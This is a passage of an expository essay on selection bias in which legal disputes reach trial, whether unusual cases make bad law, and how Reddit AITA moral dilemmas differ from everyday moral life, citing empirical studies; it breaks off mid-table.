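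Priest and Klein would expect this mixture of verdicts if trials were close, but an equal blend of obviously guilty and obviously innocent defendants would give similar percentages. The many verdicts of partial guilt are a better sign that some tried cases fell between those extremes. Klerman concludes that the results fit both the models in which one side knows more and Priest and Klein's model, given that defendants had more at stake. A convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king, while the prosecutor got no money from a conviction.

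The records contain no verdict for 68 of the 128 cases known to have settled, and jurors may have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman argues that the cases without verdicts could cancel out the difference only if they were implausibly unlike the others.

The third set comes from New York, where courts require lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to file a statement when a claim ends, even if it never reached court. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential records of 292,689 claims from Manhattan and the Bronx between 2004 and 2013. Clients abandoned 13.2 percent of the claims and settled 84.2 percent, courts decided 1.3 percent, and the outcome of the rest is unknown. Plaintiffs won only 29 percent of the decided claims, but received $315,187 on average when they did. The average across all decided claims, including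 those that brought nothing, was $92,534, compared with an average settlement of $89,168.

Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, took this as a sign that selection may be small or non-existent. The distribution of settlements also looked much like the distribution of judgments once they multiplied each judgment by the 29 percent chance of winning. Formal tests rejected the hypothesis that the two were identical, mainly because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000. To explain the similarity, they built a model in which each side misjudges the damages by some percentage, and the size of the claim doesn't affect whether it goes to trial.

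But equal averages don't show that tried and settled claims were alike. A claim with a 60 percent chance of winning $150,000 and one with a 29 percent chance of winning $315,000 are both worth about $90,000. If people settled the first kind and tried the second, the averages would match even though the merits were very different. Helland and colleagues show that more general versions of the standard models, including Priest and Klein's, can produce the same data. Their comparison also leaves out abandoned claims, many of which were probably weak. In medieval England, juries found the accused innocent most often in the cases that had been dropped.

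### How often people settle

Only about 1 percent of American disputes went to trial. Priest and Klein inferred that the other 99 percent settled, which would mean that the parties predicted outcomes very accurately, so they expected their limit to describe real courts. But a dispute can also end when the plaintiff gives up or a judge rules on a motion without a trial.

The widespread belief that 95 percent of cases settle may come from counting every case that doesn't reach trial as a settlement. In a classic study of closed car insurance claims, H. Laurence Ross found that 4 percent went to trial, 32 percent ended with no trial and no payment, and 64 percent settled. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers later estimated settlement rates of 57.7 and 71.6 percent in two American federal districts, where judges disposed of about 13 percent of cases on motions. Helland and colleagues think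 even these rates are too high, because court dockets often don't distinguish a settlement from an abandoned claim.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* gives around two thirds as a reasonable figure for the settlement rate in the United States. In other countries the rate is often 20 percent or lower. Many parties therefore fail to agree even though settling would save them both money. In Priest and Klein's model, this implies that the two sides' estimates are often far apart, so trials include many disputes well away from the standard. Plaintiffs' win rate at trial then depends partly on the whole population of disputes. In the top row of the table of win rates, for example, nearly half of all disputes were tried and plaintiffs won 28.5 percent of the trials.

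Priest and Klein also misjudged the cost of a trial. They assumed that the saving from settling, as a share of the judgment, $(C - S)/J$, was about one third, because American lawyers commonly charge a third of the winnings. But a client who pays a third of either a settlement or a judgment saves no lawyers' fees by settling. The one-third figure also leaves out the defendant's costs. If the true saving is smaller, then smaller disagreements between the parties are enough to cause a trial, and a given settlement rate implies different errors in the parties' estimates from those Priest and Klein inferred.

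New York's injury claims do look close to the limit, since 98.5 percent of those that clients didn't abandon were settled. Yet plaintiffs won 29 percent of the decided claims, not the 50 percent that Priest and Klein's model predicts at the limit. In the model's terms, defendants must have had more at stake than plaintiffs, or one of its other assumptions must fail. A high settlement rate alone therefore doesn't justify assuming that plaintiffs win half the decided claims in these courts.

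### Do win rates approach 50 percent?

Most studies that only test whether plaintiffs win half of all trials find that they don't. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato found that plaintiffs won about 80 percent of the Japanese judgments they examined over deaths in car crashes. In 1990, Eisenberg compared win rates across American federal districts and types of case and rejected the 50 percent prediction. These results can't refute the Fifty-Percent Limit Hypothesis by themselves, because the two sides' stakes may have been unequal and trials may have been too common for the hypothesis to apply.

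Joel Waldfogel ran a fairer test in a 1995 article. He grouped American federal cases by judge and type of case and compared the trial rate in each group with the plaintiffs' win rate. Plaintiffs won close to half of the trials in groups where trials were rare, at around 10 percent of cases, but their win rates varied widely in groups where trials were common. He later found that win rates moved towards 50 percent between the early and late stages of litigation, whereas a model in which one side is better informed predicts that they move away from it.

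Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, repeated the comparison in Taiwan, where settlement is rare and parties have much less power than Americans to obtain each other's documents. Of 476,709 cases, 24 percent settled, counting every case the plaintiff withdrew as a settlement. When they grouped the cases by court, region, type of procedure and subject, groups with higher settlement rates had win rates closer to 50 percent. Leaving out debt cases, a settlement rate 10 points higher went with a win rate only about one point closer to 50 percent. Among cases worth more than $75,000, they detected no relation.

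They also found that people settled less often when more money was at stake, as Priest and Klein's condition for trial implies. But win rates came closer to 50 percent as the stakes rose, which is puzzling because fewer settlements should mean weaker selection. Chang and Hubbard credit Klerman with a possible explanation. A small claim is worth filing only if the plaintiff is likely to win, while a large one can be worth filing even if the outcome is doubtful. Suits over small sums would then already be one-sided before anyone began to negotiate.

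Evidence of this kind can support the model but can't easily rule out rival models. Jonah Gelbach showed in 2016 that a general version of Priest and Klein's model can fit nearly any combination of settlement and win rates. Chang and Hubbard accept this, and their tests assume that hidden factors, such as unequal stakes, don't vary systematically between their groups. They think the pattern counts against models in which only one side has private information, but not against models in which both do.

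The Taiwanese figures also show that a body of judgments can be largely uncontested. Plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 85 percent of decided cases. More than half of the cases in the main analysis concerned loans and unpaid debts, mostly brought by companies against individuals. In statistics on a closely matching category, about 70 percent of cases ended in a default judgment, which a court can give when the other side doesn't appear, and lenders won 95 percent outright. Few of these borrowers had anything to dispute. Their cases are in the court record because they didn't pay, and need not have been close.

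Which disputes reach trial can also depend on who is suing. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997), by Theodore Eisenberg and Henry Farber, starts from the idea that individuals vary more than companies in how burdensome they find litigation. People who mind it least will press on with claims that others would drop or settle. In over 200,000 federal suits, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than corporate ones and won less often. Such plaintiffs, like the quarrelsome farmer in Holleman's land dispute, can be over-represented in court whether or not their cases are close.

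The Trial Selection Hypothesis therefore has much better support than any prediction about who wins. Malpractice judgments include too many blameless doctors, and judgments in Taiwan include many borrowers who clearly owed the money. A developer who assumed that both sets consisted of close cases would misread them in opposite directions, and could not detect the mistake from the win rate alone.

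## Do general rules drawn from single disputes fit ordinary situations badly?

Lawyers read judgments mostly for rules. When a court explains why one party won, people outside the dispute start to plan around the explanation. A rule that suits an unusual dispute may then govern thousands of ordinary situations unlike it.

In 1870 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called it a merit of the common law, which judges build up through their decisions, that it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". In 1904, dissenting from a Supreme Court ruling against a giant railway merger, he wrote that "great cases, like hard cases, make bad law". He thought that strong public feeling about the case had led his colleagues to bend settled principles. Holmes saw no conflict between the two remarks, because he regarded such cases as exceptions. *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, a 2006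 paper by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, argues that any case can distort the rule that comes out of it, simply because a judge has to decide it.

### What "hard" meant

The saying "hard cases make bad law" was already familiar to English judges in the 1830s. Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, traces it to disputes such as *Hodgens v Hodgens* (1837), in which a father whose wealthy wife had left him asked for money from her property to support their children. The law did not require a mother to support her children while their father was alive. A court in Dublin helped him anyway, and the House of Lords reversed its decision. "Hard" here meant harsh on someone who deserved sympathy. Such a case need not be a close one, because the difficulty was that the existing rule clearly decided against that person.

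The temptation is clearer in a recent American case. Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for what she took to be an action film set in the Arabian desert. The film-makers dubbed over her lines to insult the prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats after the trailer appeared on YouTube. She sued to have it taken down, claiming copyright in her brief performance. Normally only someone with artistic control over a film counts as its author, because film-making would become very costly if everyone who worked on a film had rights in it. A panel of federal appeal judges still ruled for her in 2014, but a larger group of judges from the same court reversed the ruling a year later.

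### Schauer's argument

Schauer argues that a court deciding a case makes a rule for many future situations, and that it needs a fair picture of those situations to make a good rule. In his account, the judge tends to treat the case at hand as typical because it is in front of her and she has to decide it. But the case is probably not typical, because people don't often take ordinary disputes to court.

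The claim that decisions make rules is the easiest to defend. Schauer checked the 222 briefs filed in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004, and every one quoted an earlier decision of the Court. Even a judge who announces no rule gives reasons, and a reason always covers more than one case. But judges can limit how much law a strange case makes by deciding it on narrow grounds or leaving the opinion unpublished. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances".

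Rule-makers also clearly need a fair picture of the situations their rules will cover. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *The Trouble with Cases*, give the example of a speed limit, which should suit the whole range of drivers and not just the best or the worst. They accept that a rule may deliberately restrict ordinary people too much to prevent rare disasters. Even then, the rule-maker has to know how rare the disasters are.

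Most of the controversy concerns how judges think. Schauer relies mainly on the *availability heuristic*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who has just heard about a death from a rattlesnake bite is likely to overestimate how many people die from snake bites compared with bee stings. Schauer also cites *anchoring*, in which people adjust too little from the first example they consider, even when they know it may mislead them, and *issue framing*, in which the features that stand out in one case determine which features people look for in others. He also thinks having to reach a verdict narrows a judge's attention, much as pilots who are busy with the controls can fail to see another aircraft.

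Some psychologists regard availability as a useful guide, since common things are often easy to recall. Schauer replies that experiments have separated the ease of remembering something from what people remember, and that ease alone often sways their judgments. He also argues that the experimental results already reflect any useful information in a vivid example, so seeing a case does more harm than good. The experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because judges read legal arguments from both sides and earlier decisions, while a person guessing how often people die of snake bites has no comparable information.

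Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, cites an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that comes closer to what judges do. Participants decided whether someone was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on the internet, which depended partly on whether an internet bulletin board was like a newspaper. Some read that the defendant had a good character, and others that he had a bad one. Those who read that he had a good character tended to find in his favour, and they also changed their view of whether a bulletin board was like a newspaper to fit that decision. Their feelings about one man had changed their answer to a general question unrelated to him. Rachlinski says only that rules would suffer if judges behave in the same way.

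In another study he describes, people set punitive damages for a shocking fraud, for reckless conduct that had caused a physical injury, or for both. Those who saw only one case awarded more for the fraud, while those who saw both awarded more for the injury. Courts, like the first group, see one case at a time. A more direct test of Schauer's premise would ask some judges to write a rule while deciding a case and others to write one without a case. Schauer leaves it to others to test whether real cases distort rules more than imagined ones do.

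The premise that litigated cases are unusual has the best support. The evidence for the Trial Selection Hypothesis shows that tried disputes differ from settled ones, though they aren't always closer calls. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that lawyers choose which cases to press. A tobacco company might settle two dozen claims, accept defeat in a dozen more, and appeal only against a smoker who had ignored especially clear warnings and gone on smoking after falling ill. The smokers' lawyers would appeal on behalf of their most sympathetic client. A judge who took the first smoker as typical would make a different rule from one who took the second as typical.

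Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama city commissioner in charge of the police sued over an advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained small factual errors, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can't win a libel case unless the publisher knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the rule would almost certainly have been different if the case had been more typical, such as one in which a newspaper accused a local official of financial wrongdoing. They point out that no other country has adopted the rule. But American courts also protect speech more strongly than foreign courts in other areas, so the comparison can't show how much the facts of this case shaped the rule. Schauer doesn't claim that the rule is wrong. He offers his examples only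 to show that such distortion can happen, since he might have picked unrepresentative ones himself.

### Laws made after notorious events

Legislators don't have to decide a case before they make a rule, but a notorious event can affect them much as a case affects a judge. Schauer and Zeckhauser point to the many American laws named after victims. Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities, is named after a murdered child. The Brady Law on gun control is named after the press secretary whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill President Reagan, although gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. Politicians may know that a law fits the general problem badly and still find it hard to vote against it when a grieving family supports it.

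Their most detailed example is the July 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Harvard professor and leading scholar of African American studies. The door of his house in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had jammed, and when he and his driver tried to force it open, a passer-by reported two possible burglars. Sergeant James Crowley answered the call, quarrelled with Gates and arrested him for disorderly conduct. The authorities dropped the charge, but the mayor, the governor and the president became involved.

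Some commentators saw Gates's arrest as proof that the police could humiliate even a distinguished black professor in his own home. Others saw the criticism as an elitist attack on a respected officer who taught his colleagues how to avoid racial profiling. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that the arrest was a poor guide to profiling on either view. They say profiling more often involves a white officer telling young black people on the street to move along, or stopping a black driver in a white neighbourhood on general suspicion. Crowley, by contrast, was investigating a reported burglary, and Gates was a small, neatly dressed, middle-aged man with a cane. Cambridge appointed a commission to recommend changes, and Schauer and Zeckhauser expected it to influence policy. But they were writing only weeks after the arrest, so the example shows that a famous case can be atypical, not that it produced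 a bad rule.

Rachlinski describes a law that Congress passed after chemical waste began leaking into gardens and basements in the late 1970s in Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had once dumped thousands of barrels. The law allowed the government to clean up such sites and recover the cost from anyone who had left waste there or had ever owned the land, even if they had taken reasonable care. This suited Love Canal, where a single company had left the waste and could afford to pay. At many other sites several companies were responsible and some were insolvent, so the others had to pay the insolvent companies' share. The law also set cleanup standards that made sense for a residential area but were wasteful on empty land.

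Rachlinski mainly objects that Congress designed its solution to hazardous waste around one site. He compares this to overfitting in statistics, where a formula matches its original data so closely that it picks up their quirks and predicts new data badly. The availability heuristic might explain why Congress acted at all. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous-waste disposal sixteenth among the country's environmental problems, while the public ranked chemical waste first. But vivid cases can also draw attention to problems that deserve it.

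Even a verdict without any reasons can have this effect. Other restaurants heard about the jury verdict against McDonald's over a spilled cup of hot coffee, but they were unlikely to hear about the similar suits that courts dismissed, or to think of the billions of hot drinks that hurt nobody. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee became cooler across America as a result, but they offer no measurements.

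### Do earlier cases widen the judge's view?

In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin accepts that having to decide a real dispute is more likely to distort a rule than to improve it, but she thinks traditional legal habits offer some protection. A judge who feels bound by precedent has to search earlier decisions for a rule that applies. If that rule would be harsh in the present case, the search will usually also turn up at least one case in which it worked well. If no rule applies, the judge has at least seen a wider range of facts before making a new one.

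Looking for analogies works in much the same way. Suppose one person owns the land above a cave, another owns its entrance, and earlier courts have given minerals to whoever owns the land above them. A judge might award the cave to the first person by analogy. Sherwin doubts that this is a special kind of reasoning, since caves and minerals are alike only if one rule for everything underground makes sense. The benefit comes from reading the mineral cases. Analogies also tend to produce narrow rules, which do less harm if they are wrong.

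Sherwin offers no data, and she admits that these habits can require judges to follow decisions they think mistaken. The habits survive only if judges don't reflect on them too much. She also doesn't discuss the problem that the earlier decisions are recorded cases too, which reached the law reports through much the same steps as the new one. Reading fifty of them protects a judge against the oddities of a single dispute, but not against those that most litigated disputes share. For example, a judge could read every reported cricket-ball case without learning how often balls land harmlessly in the road.

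### Courts compared with legislatures

Rachlinski agrees with much of Schauer's criticism of courts and adds to it. Judges see an injured person and a possible culprit, which encourages them to blame individuals and overlook social causes, whereas legislators spend much of their time on budgets and so are used to weighing one goal against another. But he thinks courts also have advantages. They can usually only award money or order someone to do or stop doing something, so they are less able to create an elaborate solution that fits one event too closely. They also see the same problem from different sides. For example, disputes over misleading credit-card offers may reach one court because a customer wants money back, and another because a lender is suing for payment.

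American courts can also learn from one another's mistakes. If one state's courts adopt a foolish rule, other states' courts can reject it, and lawyers and scholars can compare the results. The US Supreme Court has no peer whose solutions it can compare with its own, and no higher court to reverse it. Schauer took most of his examples from that Court because it chooses its cases carefully, and he reasoned that any distortion there should be worse elsewhere. Rachlinski thinks the Supreme Court's mistakes are the hardest to correct. Both could be right, since lower courts might make more mistakes but correct them sooner.

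Legislatures often respond to disasters, while courts deal with lasting problems such as the harm from tobacco. Rachlinski would prefer legislatures to take on the lasting problems, which call for research and a balance of interests. He thinks courts might handle disasters better because they have long experience of sorting accidents into a few workable categories.

### When a court bends a rule on purpose

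In Schauer's account, the judge makes a bad rule by mistake. In Shahshahani's formal model, the court knows exactly which rule is best but sometimes departs from that rule to help the person in front of it. The model requires two facts about each case, only one of which the law can take into account.

To illustrate, suppose a court has to set a deadline for lawsuits. Each claimant has waited for some time, $x_1$, and has an excuse of some strength, $x_2$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideally, a claimant should win if the excuse outweighs the delay. But the law can't measure excuses, so the court can only choose a deadline, $r$, and let everyone win who sued before it. If all combinations of delay and excuse are equally common, the best deadline is 0.5, which gives the right result in 75 percent of cases. The court's satisfaction with its decision is

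$$U = -\left|r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| + e\,D ,$$

where $D$ is 1 if the right party wins the present case and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is how much the court cares about that case. If the court cared only about future cases, $e$ would be 0.

A claimant with a delay of 0.6 and an excuse of 0.8 deserves to win but would lose under the best deadline. The court can help her by moving the deadline to 0.6, and will if $e$ is greater than 0.1. Under the new deadline, 74 percent of future cases are decided correctly. The table shows the results for other delays.

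| Claimant's delay | Chance that the claimant deserves to win but would lose under the best deadline | Importance needed for the court to move the deadline | Right results after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | More than 0.05 | 74.75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | More than 0.2 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 10% | More than 0.4 | 59% |

Close cases are therefore more likely than clear ones to make bad law, but that law is less bad. Important cases are more likely to make bad law because the court will move the rule further to decide them correctly, which supports Holmes's remark about great cases. If the importance of cases is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the court moves the deadline in one case in six, by an average of one eighth of the scale.

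In this model, the court never makes bad law when the law can take every relevant fact into account, however close or important the case. Only cases with some special hardship cause trouble, which is nearer to Holmes's view than to Schauer's. But the model assumes that the court knows how common each kind of situation is, and Schauer doubts this. Whether ordinary cases also make bad law therefore depends on whether judges misjudge how typical their cases are, and the evidence that they do is indirect.

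Shahshahani also considers lawyers who choose cases in order to change the law. In the model, a lawyer who can reject one case, and must then take whatever case comes next, improves the rule on average, even if the rule she wants is as far as possible from the best one. She doesn't care who wins the present case, so she turns down many in which a hardship would push the court towards a rule she dislikes, and many of those rules are bad for everyone else too. In a simpler version, each case sets the rule at its own position on the scale. There, if the rule she wants is more than a quarter of the scale from the best one, a lawyer who can reject enough cases leaves the law worse than randomly chosen cases would.

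### Can later cases correct a bad rule?

Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, claimed that the common law "works itself pure", and some cases support him. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a coach driver sued the man who had supplied his coach, claiming that hidden defects caused an accident. The court refused to make an exception to the rule that only someone with a contract could sue, and one judge warned that hard cases were apt to introduce bad law. Later courts decided the rule itself was bad. New York's highest court abandoned it for negligently made products in 1916, and the House of Lords did much the same in 1932. Shahshahani suggests that hardships such as the driver's helped judges see what the old rule had left out. If so, hard cases eventually improved the law, but this took 74 years in New York and 90 in Britain.

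Schauer gives several reasons why courts may be slow to correct a bad rule or fail to correct it at all. They follow precedent even when they doubt it, and by the time they overrule a mistake it may have influenced other rules. A clear rule, good or bad, also discourages lawsuits. People who would lose under it tend to settle or give up, so courts get few chances to change it. When a court does get a chance, it is again deciding a single case and may introduce a new mistake.

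He also worries that courts will change good rules too readily. A rule that gives the right result 99 percent of the time may look bad to judges who see only the other 1 percent. These two worries conflict, because a clear rule should discourage lawsuits in the unjust 1 percent as well. Whether courts more often keep bad rules or change good ones probably depends on how strictly they follow precedent. If they follow it strictly, people who would lose under a clear rule don't sue, and a bad rule can last, but if courts often make exceptions, those people do sue, and a good rule may gradually disappear.

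A long series of cases can't correct a distortion that all of them share. Shahshahani's clearest example is the American law on police searches. Since 1961 all American courts have had to exclude evidence that the police found through an unconstitutional search, so most privacy cases come from defendants who want to suppress proof of their guilt. Judges are reluctant to let them go free. In the 1950s and 1960s the Supreme Court ruled against criminals who had confided in undercover informants, reasoning that people can't expect privacy in what they voluntarily tell others. In the 1970s it applied the same principle to everyone's bank records and the telephone numbers they dial. Innocent people who object to surveillance have more trouble getting into court. In 2013 the Court ruled that a group of lawyers, human rights advocates and media organisations couldn't bring a challenge because their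 fear of surveillance was too speculative.

The law can still change. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the principle to records of a mobile phone's past locations, although the man who brought the case was a convicted robber. But a court that hears only from suspects has to imagine how its rule affects everyone else.

Courts can limit the damage if they can help one person without changing the rule for others. Shahshahani reinterprets equity, the flexible doctrines that judges use to soften strict law, as a way to do this. One such doctrine lets a court dismiss a claim that met the legal deadline if the claimant waited unreasonably long. Without it, a judge who sympathised with the defendant might shorten the deadline for everybody. The doctrine has to stay vague to allow such exceptions, which gives judges more room to misuse it.

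Schauer advises courts to rule narrowly and wait until they have seen several cases before making a general rule, and Sherwin agrees. Waiting helps when the problem is that one case is unusual, but when the problem is which disputes reach court, somebody has to look outside the courts. Schauer says that nobody should judge a speed limit only from the drivers who contest their tickets.

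## How far do advice-forum dilemmas differ from everyday moral life?

Advice forums look like a good place to find disputes that never reach a court, because posting is free and the disputes can be tiny. The best-known forum, r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), began with a disagreement over office air conditioning. In 2013 Marc Beaulac, a photographer who had to wear a suit at work, left the air conditioning on when a colleague dressed for the beach complained of the cold, and told her to wear a sweater. He wanted strangers to say whether he had been wrong, but the moderators of r/AskReddit, a general forum, kept rejecting his question, so he started his own forum. It was the most-viewed community on Reddit in 2022, according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025).

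The forum's small quarrels also attract researchers. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, point out that few people will ever have to allocate a kidney, while nearly everyone has to put up with awkward in-laws at a wedding. Developers trained Delphi, a research system that gives moral verdicts on one-line descriptions, partly on AITA posts. The forum is much closer to ordinary life than a court is. But if Beaulac's colleague had put on a sweater without complaining, there would have been nothing to post, and a quarrel has to go through several more steps before it becomes a post with a verdict.

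### From a quarrel to a verdict

Posters write a title that starts with "AITA" or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole?") and describe a conflict. The instructions, which The New Daily (2024) quotes, invite people to write about "any non-violent conflict" and to give both sides of the story. Requiring a conflict excludes wrongs that nobody noticed or objected to, such as a man quietly keeping the extra change a cashier gave him.

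Most posters also have some doubt about what they did. People who know they behaved badly have little to ask, and people who never thought about it won't ask either. But a poster named Carson, who was furious that his parents had given him a phone case after buying someone else a car, had little doubt. He admits in WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA* that he never really believed he was at fault and just wanted reassurance. Posters like him add cases where the writer is plainly in the right, while people who are plainly in the wrong have no similar reason to write. This may be one reason most verdicts favour the poster.

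Reagle reports that the moderators forbid stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, which excludes many of the most dramatic conflicts. Beaulac set up a second forum, r/AmItheButtface, for questions about hookups and break-ups and for moral puzzles with too little conflict for AITA. Partners still appear often on AITA, because the ban covers romance as a subject but not other quarrels between couples. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) sorted 36,163 posts by relationship and found that 49 percent concerned family and 28 percent a romantic partner. They used only posts whose writers gave their age and gender, so the mix on the whole forum may differ.

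Moderators also delete requests for advice because they want readers to assign blame. Reagle thinks the forum gives advice anyway, because most commenters add a recommendation. But the official verdict only assigns fault, usually for something that has already happened, and doesn't cover what to do next.

Readers judge a post in the comments, using one of five labels: YTA (the poster is at fault), NTA (the poster is not at fault), ESH ("everyone sucks here"), NAH ("no assholes here") or INFO (more information is needed). Other readers vote the comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot gives the post the label of the highest-scoring comment. A post that divided readers 55 to 45 can therefore get the same label as one on which they all agreed.

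Forum voters can see what others have said, which may influence their verdicts and make agreement look stronger than it is. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people two AITA dilemmas each and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. They then told some of them what share of the forum's commenters had agreed with them, and asked again. Those who learned they were in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for those in the majority, even though they saw only percentages, not arguments.

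The people who judge these dilemmas are also unrepresentative of the public. Hou and colleagues identified the gender of 18,111 commenters from their posts about themselves, and found that women had written 81 percent of the comments, although most Reddit users are men. Other things being equal, commenters were about 3 percentage points more likely to side with a poster of their own gender. This bias is small, but it would not cancel out, because more than half of the comments came from women judging women.

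Nguyen and colleagues also found that posts labelled YTA had more comments, 107.6 on average, compared with 79.4 for those labelled NTA. Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts are YTA and the other 70 are NTA. About 37 percent of all comments would then be under YTA posts. Training data made up of comments, or only of heavily discussed posts, will therefore contain a larger share of YTA cases than the forum as a whole.

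AITA readers have only the poster's account. They never heard from the colleague in beach clothes, who could have answered in a trial. Nguyen and colleagues mention a finding by Zhou, Smith and Lee that posters who described themselves in the passive voice were more likely to get a not-at-fault verdict. The wording may have swayed readers, or posters who had done less wrong may have used the passive more. If the wording did sway readers, a verdict that fits the story could still be wrong about what happened.

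Some stories may be invented. Reagle mentions a spin-off forum, r/AmITheAngel, whose users are known for calling out fakes. Nobody knows how many posts are fake, because posters are pseudonymous and readers can't check what they say. Podcasts and video channels retell AITA stories to hundreds of thousands of followers, which gives writers who want an audience a reason to make their stories dramatic.

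### What the posts are about

*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the forum's contents. The researchers downloaded 509,230 posts from April 2018 to July 2021 and kept 369,161. Most of the posts they dropped had fewer than five comments. Three of the researchers read about 500 posts and listed 29 types of dilemma. Online participants then matched 5,090 posts to these types, and a language model trained on their answers classified the rest. The model's classifications agreed with the participants' nearly as well as a single participant's did.

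For each post they also calculated a condemnation rate, the share of verdicts that blamed the poster (YTA or ESH), giving more weight to comments with more upvotes. The average was 31 percent. Weighting every comment equally produced almost the same ranking of posts, so voting affects this measure less than it affects the official label. The table shows six of the types. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a post can belong to several types.

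| Type | What the poster may have done | Share of posts | Average condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Something that a friend, relative or partner disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Behavioural overreaction | Reacted too strongly to someone's conduct or situation | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Relational omission | Failed to do what a friend, relative or partner expected | 24.0% | 23.6% |
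| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Private emotion | Felt something inappropriate that others didn't know about | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Most of the forum's posts are mundane, and 80 percent mention an identifiable relationship, such as a mother, boyfriend or manager. But the forum overrepresents occasions when families quarrel. When the researchers grouped the posts by situation, weddings made up 4.2 percent, a much larger share than they take up of most people's lives.

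An average condemnation of 31 percent is little guide to how contested the posts are. The same average could come from posts that each divided readers 69 to 31, or from a forum where readers unanimously blamed 31 posters in every 100 and unanimously cleared the rest. The average also isn't the rate of wrongdoing in everyday disputes, because it depends on who chooses to post. Nguyen and colleagues found that NTA verdicts fell from 65 percent of posts in 2018 to 55 percent in 2019, while the forum was growing fast. A change in who was posting and voting is a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in people's behaviour.

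Selection can make a more serious wrong look like a lesser one. Readers condemned cheating (45.3 percent) and deliberate deception (43.2 percent) more often than intentional harm (39.2 percent). Yudkin and colleagues regard this as some evidence of how much honesty matters, but they warn that the worst harms are probably missing from the data. A man who broke his brother's arm in a fight can't post about it, because the rules exclude violence, and he probably wouldn't need to ask whether he was wrong. The intentional harms that remain are mostly things like insults, which are easier to excuse. A model trained only on these posts could rate hurting someone on purpose as less wrong than cheating at a game.

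The same problem affects a more reassuring result. Readers were least likely to blame people for relational omissions, such as not doing a favour that a relative expected, and did so 23.6 percent of the time. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people may worry more than they need to about refusing such requests. That may be true of people who worry enough to post, who usually have some reason for refusing. But someone who knows he just couldn't be bothered to visit his mother in hospital has no reason to ask the forum whether he was wrong, so that rate doesn't show how readers would judge him.

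### A check against the general population

Reddit's users are young and mostly American, so Yudkin and colleagues ran a second study with 510 people who matched the US population on census characteristics. Each described a personal experience that had made them worry whether they were "in the wrong". Another 144 people sorted these stories into the same 29 types.

The types that were common on AITA tended to be common in these stories too. The correlation was 0.73, and the researchers had predicted at least 0.4. At that level, the frequencies on AITA account for about half of the variation in the frequencies in the stories. Condemnation of the types on the forum also correlated fairly well (0.68) with ratings of their wrongness in the second study. This is good evidence that AITA posts are not just a peculiarity of Reddit.

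But the most common type was relational transgression on AITA and unintended harm in the national sample. AITA requires posts to involve a conflict, which could explain this difference. Someone who accidentally offends a friend can often end the matter by apologising, and may remember the incident for years without having had a quarrel to post about. Violations of privacy appeared in 2.3 percent of AITA posts but in more than 10 percent of the national stories. Part of that gap may be due to classification methods, since people classified all the national stories and a model classified nearly all the forum posts.

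The check is also limited in a more basic way because both groups described conduct they had doubts about. The comparison therefore shows which kinds of dilemma people have, but not how often they have them. The second study couldn't have measured frequency because it asked each person for one story, so someone who has doubts every evening would count the same as someone who last had them years ago. Neither group described the routine situations that raised no doubts, which are the ones missing from the forum.

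### How often do moral questions come up?

Researchers have to sample people's time instead of their stories to find out how much of life involves morality. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) did this in *Morality in everyday life* with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants' phones signalled them at five random times a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. for three days. Each time, they reported whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, seen or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of the 13,240 responses, 28.9 percent reported such an act.

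Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, suspected that asking people about morality makes them find more of it. They asked 581 people how much of their daily conversation touched on moral matters, using several versions of the question, and the average answer was 21.5 percent. They then analysed short snippets of sound that the phones of 542 other people had recorded several times an hour. At least three trained assistants read each transcript. Only 4.7 percent of the 50,961 snippets had any moral content, even though the coders' definition was broad enough to include telling someone "I love you" and calling something disgusting. The researchers also used a language model to look for moral content in 111,886 private Facebook posts and found it in 2.2 percent.

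| Source | What it measures | Share with moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | The past hour, reported at random times | 28.9% |
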